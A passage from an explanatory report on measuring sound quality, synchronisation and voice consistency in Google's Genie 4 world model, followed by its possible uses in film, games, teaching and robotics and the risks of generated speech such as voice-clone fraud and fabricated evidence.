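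A common automatic measure of synchronization uses Synchformer, the timing network in Sony's SpecMaskFoley. Synchformer was trained on real videos with shifted soundtracks, and it estimates the shift by choosing among 21 values, spaced 200 milliseconds apart, from two seconds early to two seconds late. This spacing is too coarse for the broadcast standard. Sound 90 milliseconds early is at the limit of what viewers accept, but the nearest value Synchformer can choose is zero.

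OmniForcing and the larger Kandinsky model both had average timing errors of about 0.4 seconds, but an average doesn't show how the error is spread across clips. Most clips could be off by 0.4 seconds, or 80% could be perfect and 20% off by two seconds. Some of the error may also come from the network that measures it, since a clip of steady rain has no distinct events to align. Human judges also sometimes disagree with the automatic result, as they did in the comparison between Kandinsky and LTX 2.5.

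A tester can directly measure the offset between picture and sound for a single event. If a foot lands in the frame shown at 10.0 seconds and its sound starts at sample 484,800 of 48 kHz audio, the sound starts at 10.1 seconds, 100 milliseconds late. Measuring each event takes more work, but it catches one mistimed footstep among twenty good ones.

### Match between sound and event

A clip can be clean and well timed and still have the wrong sound. To test for this, researchers often use ImageBind, a network from Meta that converts both pictures and sounds into lists of numbers of the same length. Training gave matching pictures and sounds similar lists. The score is the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated:

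$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In this formula, $a$ is the list for the audio and $v$ is the list for the video. A video of a dog should score higher with the sound of a bark than with the sound of a doorbell.

The score mostly reflects whether the sound matches the general subject, so a bark at the wrong moment may lower it only slightly. It also favours sounds with a visible source, which is a more serious problem for world models. A model might well score higher if it left out the sound of a river behind the user, or the rumble of the unseen volcano in Google's dragon prompt. Optimising for this score alone could lead a world model to leave out all sounds from sources out of view.

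The score also does little to separate a plausible sound from the correct one. On physics, the newsletter Popular AI notes that one believable clip of a watermelon bursting doesn't establish that force and mass behave consistently across hundreds of variations, and it suggests repeating the same collision under changed conditions. A tester could do the same for sound by dropping the same cup on stone, carpet and wood, and asking listeners who can't see the picture to name the floor. If they can't do better than guessing, the model is producing a generic sound of a falling cup.

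### Intelligible speech

*Word error rate* measures how accurately a speech recogniser can transcribe generated speech:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, missing and added words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct text. If the woman says "these plums came in this morning" and the recogniser outputs "these plumes came this morning", one of the six words is substituted and one is missing, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%.

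Modern recognisers use context to guess unclear words, so they may correct a mumble that would confuse a listener. The measure also treats all mistakes alike, although hearing "fifty" for "fifteen" matters more in a market than hearing "a" for "the". It also needs a correct transcript to compare against, and there isn't one when a character makes up her own reply. The tester then has to specify her words in advance or ask people to write down what they hear.

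A low word error rate shows only that the words are clear. It can be zero even when a character talks fluent nonsense or a voice seems to come from the wrong person's mouth.

### Consistency over time

For voices, researchers measure *speaker similarity*. A network trained to tell speakers apart converts each recording into a list of numbers, and the score is again the cosine similarity of the two recordings' lists.

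Comparing each stretch with the one before it can hide a gradual change. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between the lists. If the voice moves 26 degrees in the same direction three times, each comparison gives 0.9, but the similarity between the first stretch and the last is only about 0.2. Testers should therefore compare each later stretch with the first.

Rain, echo, distance and shouting can also lower the score, even when the speaker is the same. Very short recordings make it less reliable.

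No equally established measure exists for the sounds of fountains, engines and crowds. A general sound-recognition network can confirm that a recording contains running water, but not that the sound comes from the same fountain.

### What the benchmarks cover

JavisBench, a 2025 benchmark for models that generate pictures and sound together, contains 10,140 captioned videos with sound. Its synchrony score looks at short windows and averages only the worst-matching frames in each, so a long stretch of good sound can't fully compensate for a bad moment. Developers have also published comparisons of their own:

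| Test | What it covers | Leading result |
|---|---|---|
| Audio score in *Cosmos 3* | Sound in finished clips | Veo 3.1, with 7.45 |
| MaineCoon's own benchmark | 20-second clips whose prompt changes halfway | MaineCoon for audio quality, though Ovi did better on timing |
| WBench, navigation | How well the view follows the user's movements | EchoWM |
| SANA-WM-Bench | Visual quality on simple and difficult camera paths | EchoWM was among the best |

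A model can generate better video than another model but worse audio. In the overview of results in *Cosmos 3*, the larger version of NVIDIA's model scores 80.0 on generating video from text, compared with 79.1 for Veo 3.1, but it scores lower than Veo 3.1 on audio. The overview gives a single score for audio, so it doesn't show whether the difference lies in the timing, the noise or the choice of sounds.

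The two world-model benchmarks in the table have the opposite gap. Zhang and colleagues report that EchoWM keeps ambient sound and speech synchronised over long sessions, but the benchmark results they highlight concern navigation and pictures. Their comparison of models' abilities gives both EchoWM and LTX-2.3, a clip generator, ticks for ambient sound, music and speech, but it records only which features developers have reported.

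None of these tests has a user walk away from a sound, come back and check whether it is still the same. This is a serious omission for a world that people explore by listening as well as looking.

### The limits Google states for Genie 4

Genie 4 has no published audio scores, so the most direct evidence of its weaknesses is the list of limitations on its model page. Google warns there that visual details and *object permanence* (things continuing to exist when nobody is looking at them) can drift. It says the drift becomes more noticeable as a simulation runs longer, after several complex edits, and when the user moves around.

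The page has only one general sentence on audio accuracy, with nothing about whether sound drifts under the same three conditions. It probably does to some extent, since the sound of a fountain is unlikely to continue after the fountain disappears from the scene.

Google claimed at launch that Genie 4's audio "adapts as the scene unfolds", according to the passages that らぼまる reproduced. A test could also check whether the sound adapts to relevant changes without drifting over time. For example, a fountain should get quieter when the user walks away, but it should not start to sound like a waterfall just because half a minute has passed.

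Another stated limitation is that Genie 4 can't simulate real places with perfect accuracy, so a recording of a famous fountain in Rome would be a poor reference for testing a generated version. A tester has to compare the generated world with its own earlier state instead.

### What viewers have noticed

Viewers have found visual errors in Google's demonstrations. Popular AI collected three from a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In the dragon race, a second castle appears as the camera moves. A castle tower changes from square to round between roughly 0:29 and 0:40. A helmet appears on the motorcyclist.

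These reports are anecdotal. Nobody counted how many towers kept their shape, and people on a forum are more likely to post a striking error than an uneventful minute. But the reports identify particular moments, so anyone can check them. Popular AI also cautions that such errors don't prove that Genie 4 has no internal representation of space.

None of the three reports is about sound, which is harder to check from memory. A viewer can pause the video to compare two towers, but has to play two stretches of splashing one after the other to compare them. The castle error's equivalent in sound would be a user turning round and hearing two fountains where there was one.

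Hands-on accounts have added little about sound so far. The newsletter Popular AI points to an early-access video by Tim Simmons of the channel *Theoretically Media*, which explores scale, consistency and the limits of interaction. The newsletter reports no audio findings from the video. It calls exploration with sound and responsive characters more convincing, but doesn't test whether the sound is accurate. Subscribers have had access only since November, so more detailed accounts may well follow.

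### The fountain test

Popular AI proposes hiding an object behind a wall, moving away, and returning to check whether the same object is still in the same place. A tester could do the same for sound with a running fountain. The test has to fit within the "around a minute" of interaction listed on Google's model page.

The opening prompt should describe a quiet walled courtyard with one small stone fountain running steadily, a gate to a side street, and no wind, people, animals or music. Other sounds would make changes in the fountain's sound harder to detect.

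| Time | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds | Stands at a marked spot, facing the fountain for five seconds and then turned 90 degrees to the right |
| 10–15 seconds | Walks out through the gate |
| 15–35 seconds | Waits where the fountain is out of view |
| 35–40 seconds | Walks back to the same spot |
| 40–50 seconds | Repeats the first ten seconds |

The two recordings at the marked spot start 40 seconds apart, and the tester is away for 30 of those seconds. As the tester walks away, the splashing should fade gradually and become muffled behind the wall. If it stops as soon as the fountain leaves the picture, the model is probably generating sound mainly for what is visible.

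**Loudness.** The tester measures the average strength of the sound, $r$, during each visit and calculates the difference in decibels:

$$\Delta L = 20 \log_{10}\frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

If the strength falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the difference is −6 decibels. However, doubling the distance from a small source in the open has about the same effect, so the tester must stand in the same place both times. Pressing the same keys doesn't ensure this. Zhang and colleagues point out that a forward command may produce little or no movement when something blocks the way, so they record both the commands and the camera's actual path. The simplest check is to compare the fountain's width on the screen in the two visits. If its shape has changed as well, this check fails and the tester should record a visual error.

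When the tester faces right, the fountain is on the left, so the left channel should be louder by a similar amount in both visits. If Genie 4 generates only one channel, the tester has to skip the direction check.

To compare the fountain's tone, the tester adjusts both recordings to the same loudness and compares how much energy each has at low, middle and high frequencies. Comparing individual samples would be pointless because running water never produces the same waveform twice. Listeners should also hear pairs of recordings without seeing the pictures and decide whether they come from the same fountain. Some pairs should come from different runs, to check that listeners can hear a difference when there is one.

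Two extra versions of the test help separate the possible causes of a failure. In one, the tester stays at the marked spot for the full 50 seconds. If the sound changes just as much, leaving the courtyard is not the cause. In the other, the tester leaves as before but types an unrelated instruction while away, such as a change in the colour of the gate. Together with the basic test, these versions cover running time, movement and edits, the three conditions under which Google expects visual drift.

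The tester should also try the whole procedure in a conventional game first. A game engine stores the fountain's position and plays a recording of a fountain, so the sound should pass. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the measurements.

One run proves very little, but access through Google's Gemini API should make dozens practical. The tester should set the pass marks beforehand, for example a difference of less than 3 decibels, sound from the correct side, and a majority of listeners hearing the same fountain. If 36 of 40 runs pass, the success rate is 90%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. Every run has to count, including those in which the fountain has disappeared. Silence in the courtyard is a failure of the audio if the fountain is still visible, and of the world's memory if it is missing.

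### The same test with a voice

To test speech, the tester can replace the fountain with a woman who sells tickets beside the gate. The tester types an instruction for her to say a sentence that lasts about five seconds, or pastes a prepared one to save time, then leaves and returns on the same schedule and has her say it again. Repeating the same sentence keeps differences in wording from being mistaken for differences in voice.

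A speaker-similarity score means little without comparisons. The tester needs one pair of recordings in which the woman repeats the sentence while the tester stays, and another pair with two different women from separate runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first pair scores 0.85 and the second 0.30. A score of 0.80 after the tester leaves and returns would then suggest the same voice, and 0.40 would suggest a new one. The tester should also calculate the word error rate for both sentences, because a voice can sound the same while its words become unclear.

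The pictures need checking as well. Popular AI notes that on the crowded Japanese platform, another plausible commuter is not an adequate replacement for a passenger who has effectively disappeared. The ticket seller could return with the same voice and a different face, or the reverse. If Genie 4 changes her requested words or generates no speech for her, that is also a result, because Google's published prompts don't show whether users can dictate a line.

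### Why a short clip can't answer the question

A ten-second clip is too short to include a 30-second absence. A longer recording might include one, but Google shortened the sequences in its demonstrations, and an editor would be most likely to cut the waiting. Editors also routinely blend the sound across a cut to avoid a jump, which could remove the change the test is meant to find.

Selecting which clips to publish is an even bigger problem. Suppose a model passes the fountain test 30% of the time. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Someone who records ten attempts and publishes the best one will almost always have a clip that passes, and it will look and sound as good as one from a model that passes 90% of the time.

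A failure in a published clip is more informative. The tower that changes from square to round shows that Genie 4 can make this kind of error even in footage Google chose to publish, though not how often.

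## What are simulated worlds with sound and speech useful for?

Most of the uses Google suggests for Genie 4 are still proposals. On the model page, Hadsell and colleagues list filmmaking, interactive learning, spatial design, "playful exploration" and training AI agents under the heading "Future applications". They describe an experiment only for robotics. They thank their trusted testers for feedback but don't describe what the testers made.

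Google DeepMind (2024) had already suggested some of these uses for the silent Genie 2, namely training agents and prototyping interactive experiences. Speech also makes it possible to practise conversations in a simulated world.

### Drafting film scenes

According to gen-ai.news, one professional use Google has in mind for Genie 4 is pre-visualisation, which means making a rough version of a scene to plan the camera positions, movements and timing before shooting it. Film crews often do this for difficult scenes, usually with drawings or simple computer animation.

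Several of Google's demonstration prompts resemble a director's notes. One starts from live-action footage of an extravagantly dressed man and follows him with a handheld camera through a theatre's backstage corridors, past performers putting on make-up. The motorcycle prompt is for a close-up from a 1995 Hong Kong romantic drama. Both describe the camerawork and acting in detail, but neither includes any dialogue.

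Dialogue would help a director most with timing. Suppose a couple argue in a kitchen for 24 seconds (60 words at 150 words a minute), and one of them walks out on the last line. With a silent draft, the director has to guess whether the actor will reach the door too early, but could hear it in a draft with speech. The director could also keep the camera on the listener, or type that a phone rings and see how the interruption changes the scene.

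Genie 4's short sessions are less of a problem for film than for other uses, because few shots last a minute. Keeping takes consistent is harder. Films usually show an argument from several angles, so the director needs a second run with the same faces, voices and words. A reference image can set what the actors look like at the start. Hadsell and colleagues say that a world begins with a text description or an image, but they don't mention a reference recording for voices. Without one, a character might sound like a different person when the camera faces the other way.

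A crew can put up with that in a draft, since it will record the real actors later. For finished footage, a clip generator such as Veo is probably better, because it doesn't have to respond live.

### Games

Two of Google's prompts look like games. One is the dragon race, and the other is a ski run that combines a realistic mountain with digital arrows, route markers and "coin-like targets".

When a player touches a coin in a conventional game, the program removes the coin, adds a point to the score and plays a chime. Genie 4 has no such rule. It may have learned from videos of games that coins disappear with a chime, but it could also play the chime when the player misses the coin. Showing a running score would be harder, because Genie 4 has trouble with text that wasn't in the opening description.

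PC Gamer objected more broadly that conventional games have remembered more than a minute of play for decades and are probably cheaper to run than Genie 3. To illustrate the cost, the article cites Replica Studios, a startup that ran a demonstration with AI-generated dialogue and later shut down. Its operating costs reached $1,000 a day with 100,000 lines of dialogue. If that was one day's output, each line cost about a cent, and the dialogue for a player who heard 500 lines in an evening would cost $5. A recorded line costs almost nothing to replay. Generated speech has probably become cheaper since then, but a world model also has to generate every picture.

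This is a convincing argument against replacing finished games with world models, but it is weaker against using them for early prototypes, which gen-ai.news also lists as a use. A designer could test whether flying a dragon through a canyon is exciting before a team spends months building the real game in an engine. A minute is long enough to find out, and the wind and wingbeats provide much of the sense of speed.

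Sound also gives players information. In a shooter, footsteps behind a wall warn the player that someone is coming. If a world model generates footsteps when nobody is there, the player prepares for an enemy who doesn't exist. That would ruin a competitive game, though it might work in a horror game. "Playful exploration" is the vaguest of Google's future applications, but subscribers can already try it because it doesn't need a score, a winner or reliable sound cues.

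### Visiting places

Google's Diego Rivas told heise online that users of Genie 3 kept typing requests such as "take me to New York" or "show me my hometown". Google responded by letting them start a world from Street View, its collection of street-level photographs, at first only for places in the United States. A geography class could use this to walk around a distant city.

Street View's photographs contain no sound, so if Genie 4 worked from the same pictures, it would have to invent everything the class heard. It might add church bells to a street with no church nearby or give passers-by the wrong accent, and pupils who had never been there couldn't tell which details were wrong.

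Historical settings have the same problem, and users have fewer ways to check what they hear. A passer-by in ancient Rome who explains the grain supply may be mistaken, because an improvising character is no more reliable than the language model behind it. A confident voice in a realistic street will probably make the mistake more persuasive than written text would. Teachers could use this by asking pupils to find the errors.

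### Practising conversations

Medical schools hire actors to play patients so that students can practise asking about symptoms or breaking bad news before doing it for real. Language teachers use role play for similar reasons. A voice assistant can already play a patient or a ticket clerk. A generated world adds a face, a body and surroundings, so a patient can wince while saying she is fine, and a language learner can practise understanding a clerk over the noise of a station.

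The Japanese railway platform from Google's demonstrations would be a good place for a language lesson. A learner could ask the inspector which train to take, then try to follow his answer while the crowd talks and the engine runs. But the users in Google's recordings typed, and a learner who types can practise vocabulary and listening but not pronunciation or replying at the pace of conversation.

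Typing also takes up much of the session. If each question takes 15 seconds to type and the inspector's answer takes five, a one-minute session has room for three questions. A minute is far too short for a medical consultation, but it may be enough to practise one difficult moment, such as telling a patient that a scan has found a tumour. A student could repeat that moment with ten patients who react in different ways.

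An actor who plays a patient for medical students learns the facts of the case, for example that the chest pain began on Tuesday and that her father died of a heart attack. If a generated patient says Tuesday and later Friday, the student can't tell whether the patient is confused or the model has made an error. A language model given a written case could keep the facts consistent, but it wouldn't necessarily control the other sounds. A generated cough might sound convincing but be typical of a different illness. A film audience wouldn't notice, but a medical student might learn to associate that cough with the wrong disease.

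On the model page, Google DeepMind lists "interactive learning" only as a future application and gives no results from learners. Computer-simulated patients have existed for decades, but many follow cases that clinicians wrote in advance, so success with them would not show that practice with an improvising character works as well.

A fair test would randomly divide students into three groups. One would practise in the generated world, another would have the same conversations by voice alone, and the last would practise with actors. Examiners who didn't know which group each student was in would then rate every student in a conversation with a real person. Without the voice-only group, the study might show that practice helps, but not that the generated world adds anything.

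### What a robot could learn from sound

An *agent* is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, and it can control a game character or a physical robot. Google wants to use Genie 4's worlds to teach agents such as SIMA new skills. Pictures alone leave out much of the information such an agent could use.

One of Google's prompts shows a UR5, an industrial robot arm, dispensing liquid from a pipette into a laboratory plate and setting off tiny electric sparks. The prompt doesn't mention sound. In a real laboratory, the same arm might encounter all of these:

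| Sound | What the robot could learn | Why a camera might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Footsteps behind the arm | Someone is approaching | The camera faces the plate |
| A tap from the pipette | The tip has touched the plate | The tip hides the point of contact |
| A rising whine from a centrifuge | A bearing may be failing | The machine looks normal from outside |
| A smoke alarm | It should stop work | The smoke is in another room |
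| "Not that plate" | It has chosen the wrong plate | The speaker is out of view |

Audio also captures very short events better than video does. If the pipette knocks against the plate for five milliseconds, the whole contact can fall between two frames of a 24-frame-per-second video, but a microphone sampling 48,000 times per second records 240 samples of it. Roboticists have fitted microphones to robot grippers for this reason.

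A robot can also detect contact without sound. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a test in which Argon, a Google model with strong spatial reasoning, controlled a real arm. It stood a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. Argon checked a picture from the wrist camera after every step, and it could command the arm to move until it touched something. The published instructions don't mention a microphone. Sound may add little to a task like this, but a force sensor in the arm can't detect a person shouting from across the room.

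### Google's robot experiments

Hadsell and colleagues write that their experiment, in which Argon sends its plan to Genie 4 as text captions, "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations". Their description of the experiment gives no success rate and doesn't mention sound. The experiment shows a way to direct a simulated robot, but it doesn't show that any robot learned a skill in the simulation.

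Rao describes a similar test with Gemini Omni in more detail. The generated video showed robot hands and five Scrabble tiles with the letters G, R, A, N and O, and Argon had to get the hands to spell its own name. It worked in a loop:

1. Argon inspected frames from the latest video.
2. It wrote a prompt that described the next movements, with a time for each.
3. Omni generated the next stretch of video.
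4. Argon checked the new frames and adjusted its prompt.

The hands finished the word after 33 steps. The loop used only pictures, so sound did not affect Argon's decisions. Argon's instructions also suggest weaknesses in Omni. Argon had to request one simple movement at a time and state which areas became empty after an object moved, perhaps because Omni otherwise sometimes left a copy of a tile behind.

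This is good evidence that Argon can detect and correct errors in a generated scene. It is much weaker evidence that Argon can control a robot, because Argon described the movements in words and Omni drew them. A real robot hand needs exact joint positions and forces, and a tile that slides correctly in a video might stick to a real table.

Another of Rao's examples did carry over to a real machine. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, had to put soda cans in a bin opened by a foot pedal. Argon built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, and practised balancing on three legs there. The real Spot then pressed the pedal and dropped the cans in. MuJoCo calculates forces between objects with specified shapes and weights, so it is better than a video model for practising balance. MuJoCo doesn't generate sound, so adding a world model might help with tasks that involve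 alarms, voices or unfamiliar rooms.

### Tasks that take longer than a minute

Only a small part of a long task, such as the one Google's own agents completed in Minecraft, fits into a Genie session. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents given the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in the building and survival game. The agents had no assigned roles. They wrote 2,783 programs to control their players, exchanged text messages through the game's chat, and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

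The team had its first stone tools in Minecraft after six minutes, which is longer than any Genie 4 session. The team took 1 hour and 42 minutes to build the portal to the game's second dimension. At one minute per session, the whole run would have needed 1,634 Genie 4 sessions, and a new world would not contain what the agents had built in the last one. Minecraft stores what they build. Agents died 605 times, and their teammates could recover the items they dropped.

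Short sessions can still be useful for short skills. A robot doesn't need an hour to practise stopping when an alarm sounds, and a developer could run the exercise in a thousand different kitchens. Drift also has less time to build up. But an agent can't use short sessions to learn how events hours apart are connected, such as a machine sounding slightly rough in the morning and failing in the afternoon.

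### Plausible sounds can teach the wrong lesson

Google calls Genie 4's realistic environments a "key stepping stone" towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean an AI understands the real one. A convincing sound is enough for a film draft, but a robot that relies on the sound needs it to have the right cause.

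Suppose a robot screws lids onto jars, half of the jars seal properly, and a click normally means that a jar has sealed. This figure and those below are invented.

| | Real jars | Generated jars |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed jars that click | 90% | 90% |
| Unsealed jars that click | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance that a jar is sealed after a click** | **95%** | **60%** |

The generated jars click too often because the model has learned that lids click but not exactly when, though each click sounds realistic. A robot trained on these jars learns that clicks are unreliable, so it may ignore them in a real factory, where they are very reliable.

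Sounds can also be more reliable signals in a generated world than in reality. If every failing pump squeals in simulation but only half of real ones do, a robot trained there learns that quiet pumps are healthy and would miss half of real failures. A robot without a microphone might do better, because it would have learned to check the pressure gauge.

A developer could check whether generated sound teaches a robot false cues by training two copies of its control system in the same generated worlds, one with sound and one without, and then testing both on a real robot with a working microphone. If the copy trained with sound does better in the generated worlds but worse on real jars, it has learned false cues. A third copy, trained with recordings of real jars, would show whether the problem is the generated sound or how the robot uses sound in general. Google has not published such a comparison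 for Genie 4.

Until someone runs an experiment, generated sound is probably safer for testing robots than for training them, because a misleading sound in a test would waste the developer's time rather than teach the robot a bad habit. A developer could generate hundreds of rooms in which someone shouts "stop" from behind the robot. If the robot keeps moving in some of them, the developer can repeat those cases with a real person at a safe distance.

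## What new risks does generated human speech bring?

Generated speech can mislead people as well as robots. A silent world could already show an invented event, but nobody in it could ask for money, confess to a crime or give medical advice aloud. Voice generators and video tools have been able to produce such speech for some time, so it also matters what a live, explorable world adds. There seem to be no published reports of anyone misusing Genie 4, which subscribers have had only since 18 November, so most of the evidence comes from comparable systems.

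### Impersonation

In the simplest voice fraud, a scammer makes a phone call using a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a real person. A grandmother might hear what sounds like her grandson saying he has had an accident and needs bail money within the hour.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, from two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who weren't told that some voices were synthetic, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" in 83% of trials that paired a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

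Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which suggests that a clone is easier to detect in a long conversation.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a newer and larger experiment, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged two real recordings of one speaker to be the same person only 69% of the time. When they compared a real recording with a clone, which was made from one of those real recordings, the rate was 59%, just ten percentage points lower. The 59% figure alone therefore makes the clones seem less convincing than they were.

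The figure for real voices was probably low because Tang and Groh paired clips from separate interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice sounds different from one day, room or microphone to the next. When both clips came from the same recording, the figure rose to 91%. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their answers for one dataset, which may have made their voices easier to match.

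Neither experiment tested the grandmother's situation. Barrington and colleagues used the voices of strangers, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials the listener did not correctly name the public figure. Someone who has known a voice for twenty years may notice a wrong vowel that a stranger would miss, but may also be too frightened to notice it.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested listeners in a setting closer to a scam. They played 16 openings of scam calls, half human and half synthetic, to 22 listeners, who identified only 37.5% correctly. The study was very small, with only four voices, and the synthetic ones were generic, not cloned. The human speakers also read out scripted hesitations such as "um", which may have made them sound artificial. The result is weak evidence that people do worse than guessing, but it fits the general finding that they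 are unreliable at telling synthetic speech from human speech.

Practice does little to help people detect fake speech. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners in one large experiment spotted about 73% of fake speech, and hearing examples beforehand improved their detection only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

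Even a listener who detects cloned voices better than chance can't rely on that ability as a defence, because most calls are genuine. If 1 in 100 urgent calls from relatives were a clone (an invented figure) and people did as well as Barrington and colleagues' second group, they would suspect about 6 of the 10 clones in 1,000 calls, and about 323 of the 990 real relatives. If they hung up on every voice they suspected, nearly all of those calls would be from real relatives.

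#### How much money people lose

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime in the United States, was the first edition with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That section includes 22,364 complaints. The breakdown below also draws on iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*.

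| Type of complaint | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| All complaints that involve AI | $893 million |
| Investment scams that involve AI | $632 million |
| Business email fraud with AI-written emails or cloned voices | Over $30 million |
| "Distress scams" with cloned voices of relatives | Just over $5 million |

The scam call to a grandmother, the best-known example of voice fraud, accounts for $5 million, less than 1% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Cloned voices also appear in other categories, so $5 million is not the total for voice cloning. The true figures are probably higher. The FBI itself warns that its AI numbers may be too low, according to iTnews, and victims who never realise that a voice was synthetic can't report it as AI. Older people lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for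 older people.

The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to all impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Many impostors use their own voices or send text messages, so this rise is poor evidence about voice cloning.

#### Why a fraudster would probably use something else

A dedicated cloning tool is better than a world model for almost all of these crimes. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a 40-second call in President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call needed no pictures. According to Barrington and colleagues, the magician who made the recording earned $150 for it and used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month.

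A fraudster needs a particular voice and particular words, and Google hasn't shown that Genie 4 can supply either. A description such as "a worried man of 25 from Texas" fits many voices, though a model trained on a lot of video might well have learned to imitate famous people. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Genie 4 can do so.

An explorable world would be more useful to a fraudster in a video call. Someone posing as the victim's grandson could appear to be in a hospital corridor and turn the camera to show a doctor coming through the door. But if the fraudster has to type every instruction, the victim has to wait for each reply. With software that changes a caller's own face and voice, the fraudster can simply talk. Genie 4 would become more attractive to fraudsters if it accepted a voice sample and live speech, and if sessions lasted longer than a minute or two.

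### False evidence

Generated speech can turn an ambiguous video into an apparent confession. Suppose someone wants to fake a video of a local politician taking a bribe. A silent video could show the politician accepting an envelope, but the envelope might hold a birthday card. With sound, the politician can also say, "You'll have the building permit by Friday."

Matching recordings from several angles would be even more convincing, since each seems to confirm the others. Making them with Genie 4 is harder than it sounds, even though the user can choose where to stand. Walking round the two men while they talk gives one long clip from a moving camera. To get a second view of the same moment, the forger has to run the scene again, and the model generates everything afresh. The envelope might change hands two seconds later, or the politician might say "Monday". Google has not described any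 way to replay a finished event from another position, as a conventional game engine can.

Investigators can also compare the clips by their sound, because sound takes longer to reach a more distant microphone. If a car door slams 10 metres from one phone and 44 metres from another, the sound reaches them after 0.03 and 0.13 seconds. If investigators can line up the two videos by something visible, such as headlights coming on, they can check for this 0.1-second gap. A forger could correct the timing by hand, but would have to do so for every slam, footstep and word, and the gap would change if anyone moved.

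A real location makes a false scene more credible, and Project Genie can start a world from Street View. Google's *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, which predates Genie 4, gives playful examples, such as the Golden Gate Bridge under the sea. A forger could choose the street outside a politician's office. For now, Genie 4's trouble with real places and legible text would help expose the forgery. Someone who works in the street might notice a missing doorway or a shop sign full of nonsense.

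Changing the words in a real video is probably a greater danger, because everything except the speech would be genuine. Google says Gemini Omni Flash can change what people say when it edits a video. The company has restricted this ability "for now" while it works out how to offer it safely. Genie 4 builds on the same family of models, but it creates new scenes rather than editing existing footage.

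Pictures can also help people recognise a fake, because a forger who adds faces, hands and a moving camera to a voice has more to get wrong. Barrington and colleagues cite an experiment with fabricated political speeches in which people were right at least 80% of the time, and did worse when they had only the sound. The speakers were well-known politicians, so the result may not apply to strangers.

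Another risk is that people stop believing genuine recordings. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study mistook about a third of real voices for AI. In Bhatti and colleagues' small study, most listeners classified five of the eight human recordings as synthetic. A politician filmed taking a bribe can therefore easily claim that the video was generated, even if no one has ever made a successful forgery. The public will find this claim easier to believe after seeing impressive demonstrations of Genie 4.

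### Persuasion and attachment

Live conversation pressures people because it leaves little time to think. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people went along with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. This affects how to interpret the listening experiments, because recognising that something is wrong doesn't always stop people from complying. Bhatti and colleagues also describe experiments with ViKing, an automated system that combines a language model with a synthetic voice and a phone line. It got people to reveal sensitive information "at substantial rates".

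The sound of a voice may itself influence listeners. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked two groups of 50 listeners, who had not yet been told that any voices were synthetic, to rate human and synthetic voices. They rated the synthetic voices as more dominant than the human ones, and some of them as more trustworthy. Voice clones could sound as real as human voices but not more so, whereas people judge some AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of actual people.

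These ratings do not show whether the voices can persuade people. Each voice spoke one sentence from a passage about rainbows, with no request to the listener. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and avoided hesitations in all the recordings, which may have made the human speakers sound less human than usual.

In the best-known controlled trial of attachment to a speaking chatbot, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. In the revised version of their paper, the assigned mode had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. In every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results. That could mean that heavy use does harm, or that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

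Research on young children has mostly looked at learning. In a 2022 experiment by Ying Xu and colleagues, a talking program or an adult read a story to 117 children aged three to six. When the program asked questions during the story, the children understood it better, much as they did when an adult asked. The study did not measure attachment, but it shows that a machine can hold a small child's attention by talking. Project Genie is restricted to adult subscribers, which reduces children's exposure, but a parent can still let a child use it.

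Genie 4 is less suited to forming a lasting attachment than a chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation and can become part of someone's day. Its characters exist for a minute or two, and Google hasn't described any memory that carries over to the next session. Persuasion needs less time. A campaign could build a flooded street where the user helps an old woman out of her house, and she names the mayor who cut the budget for flood defences. Because the user has walked through the water and spoken to her, they may later remember the scene more as something that happened than as an advertisement.

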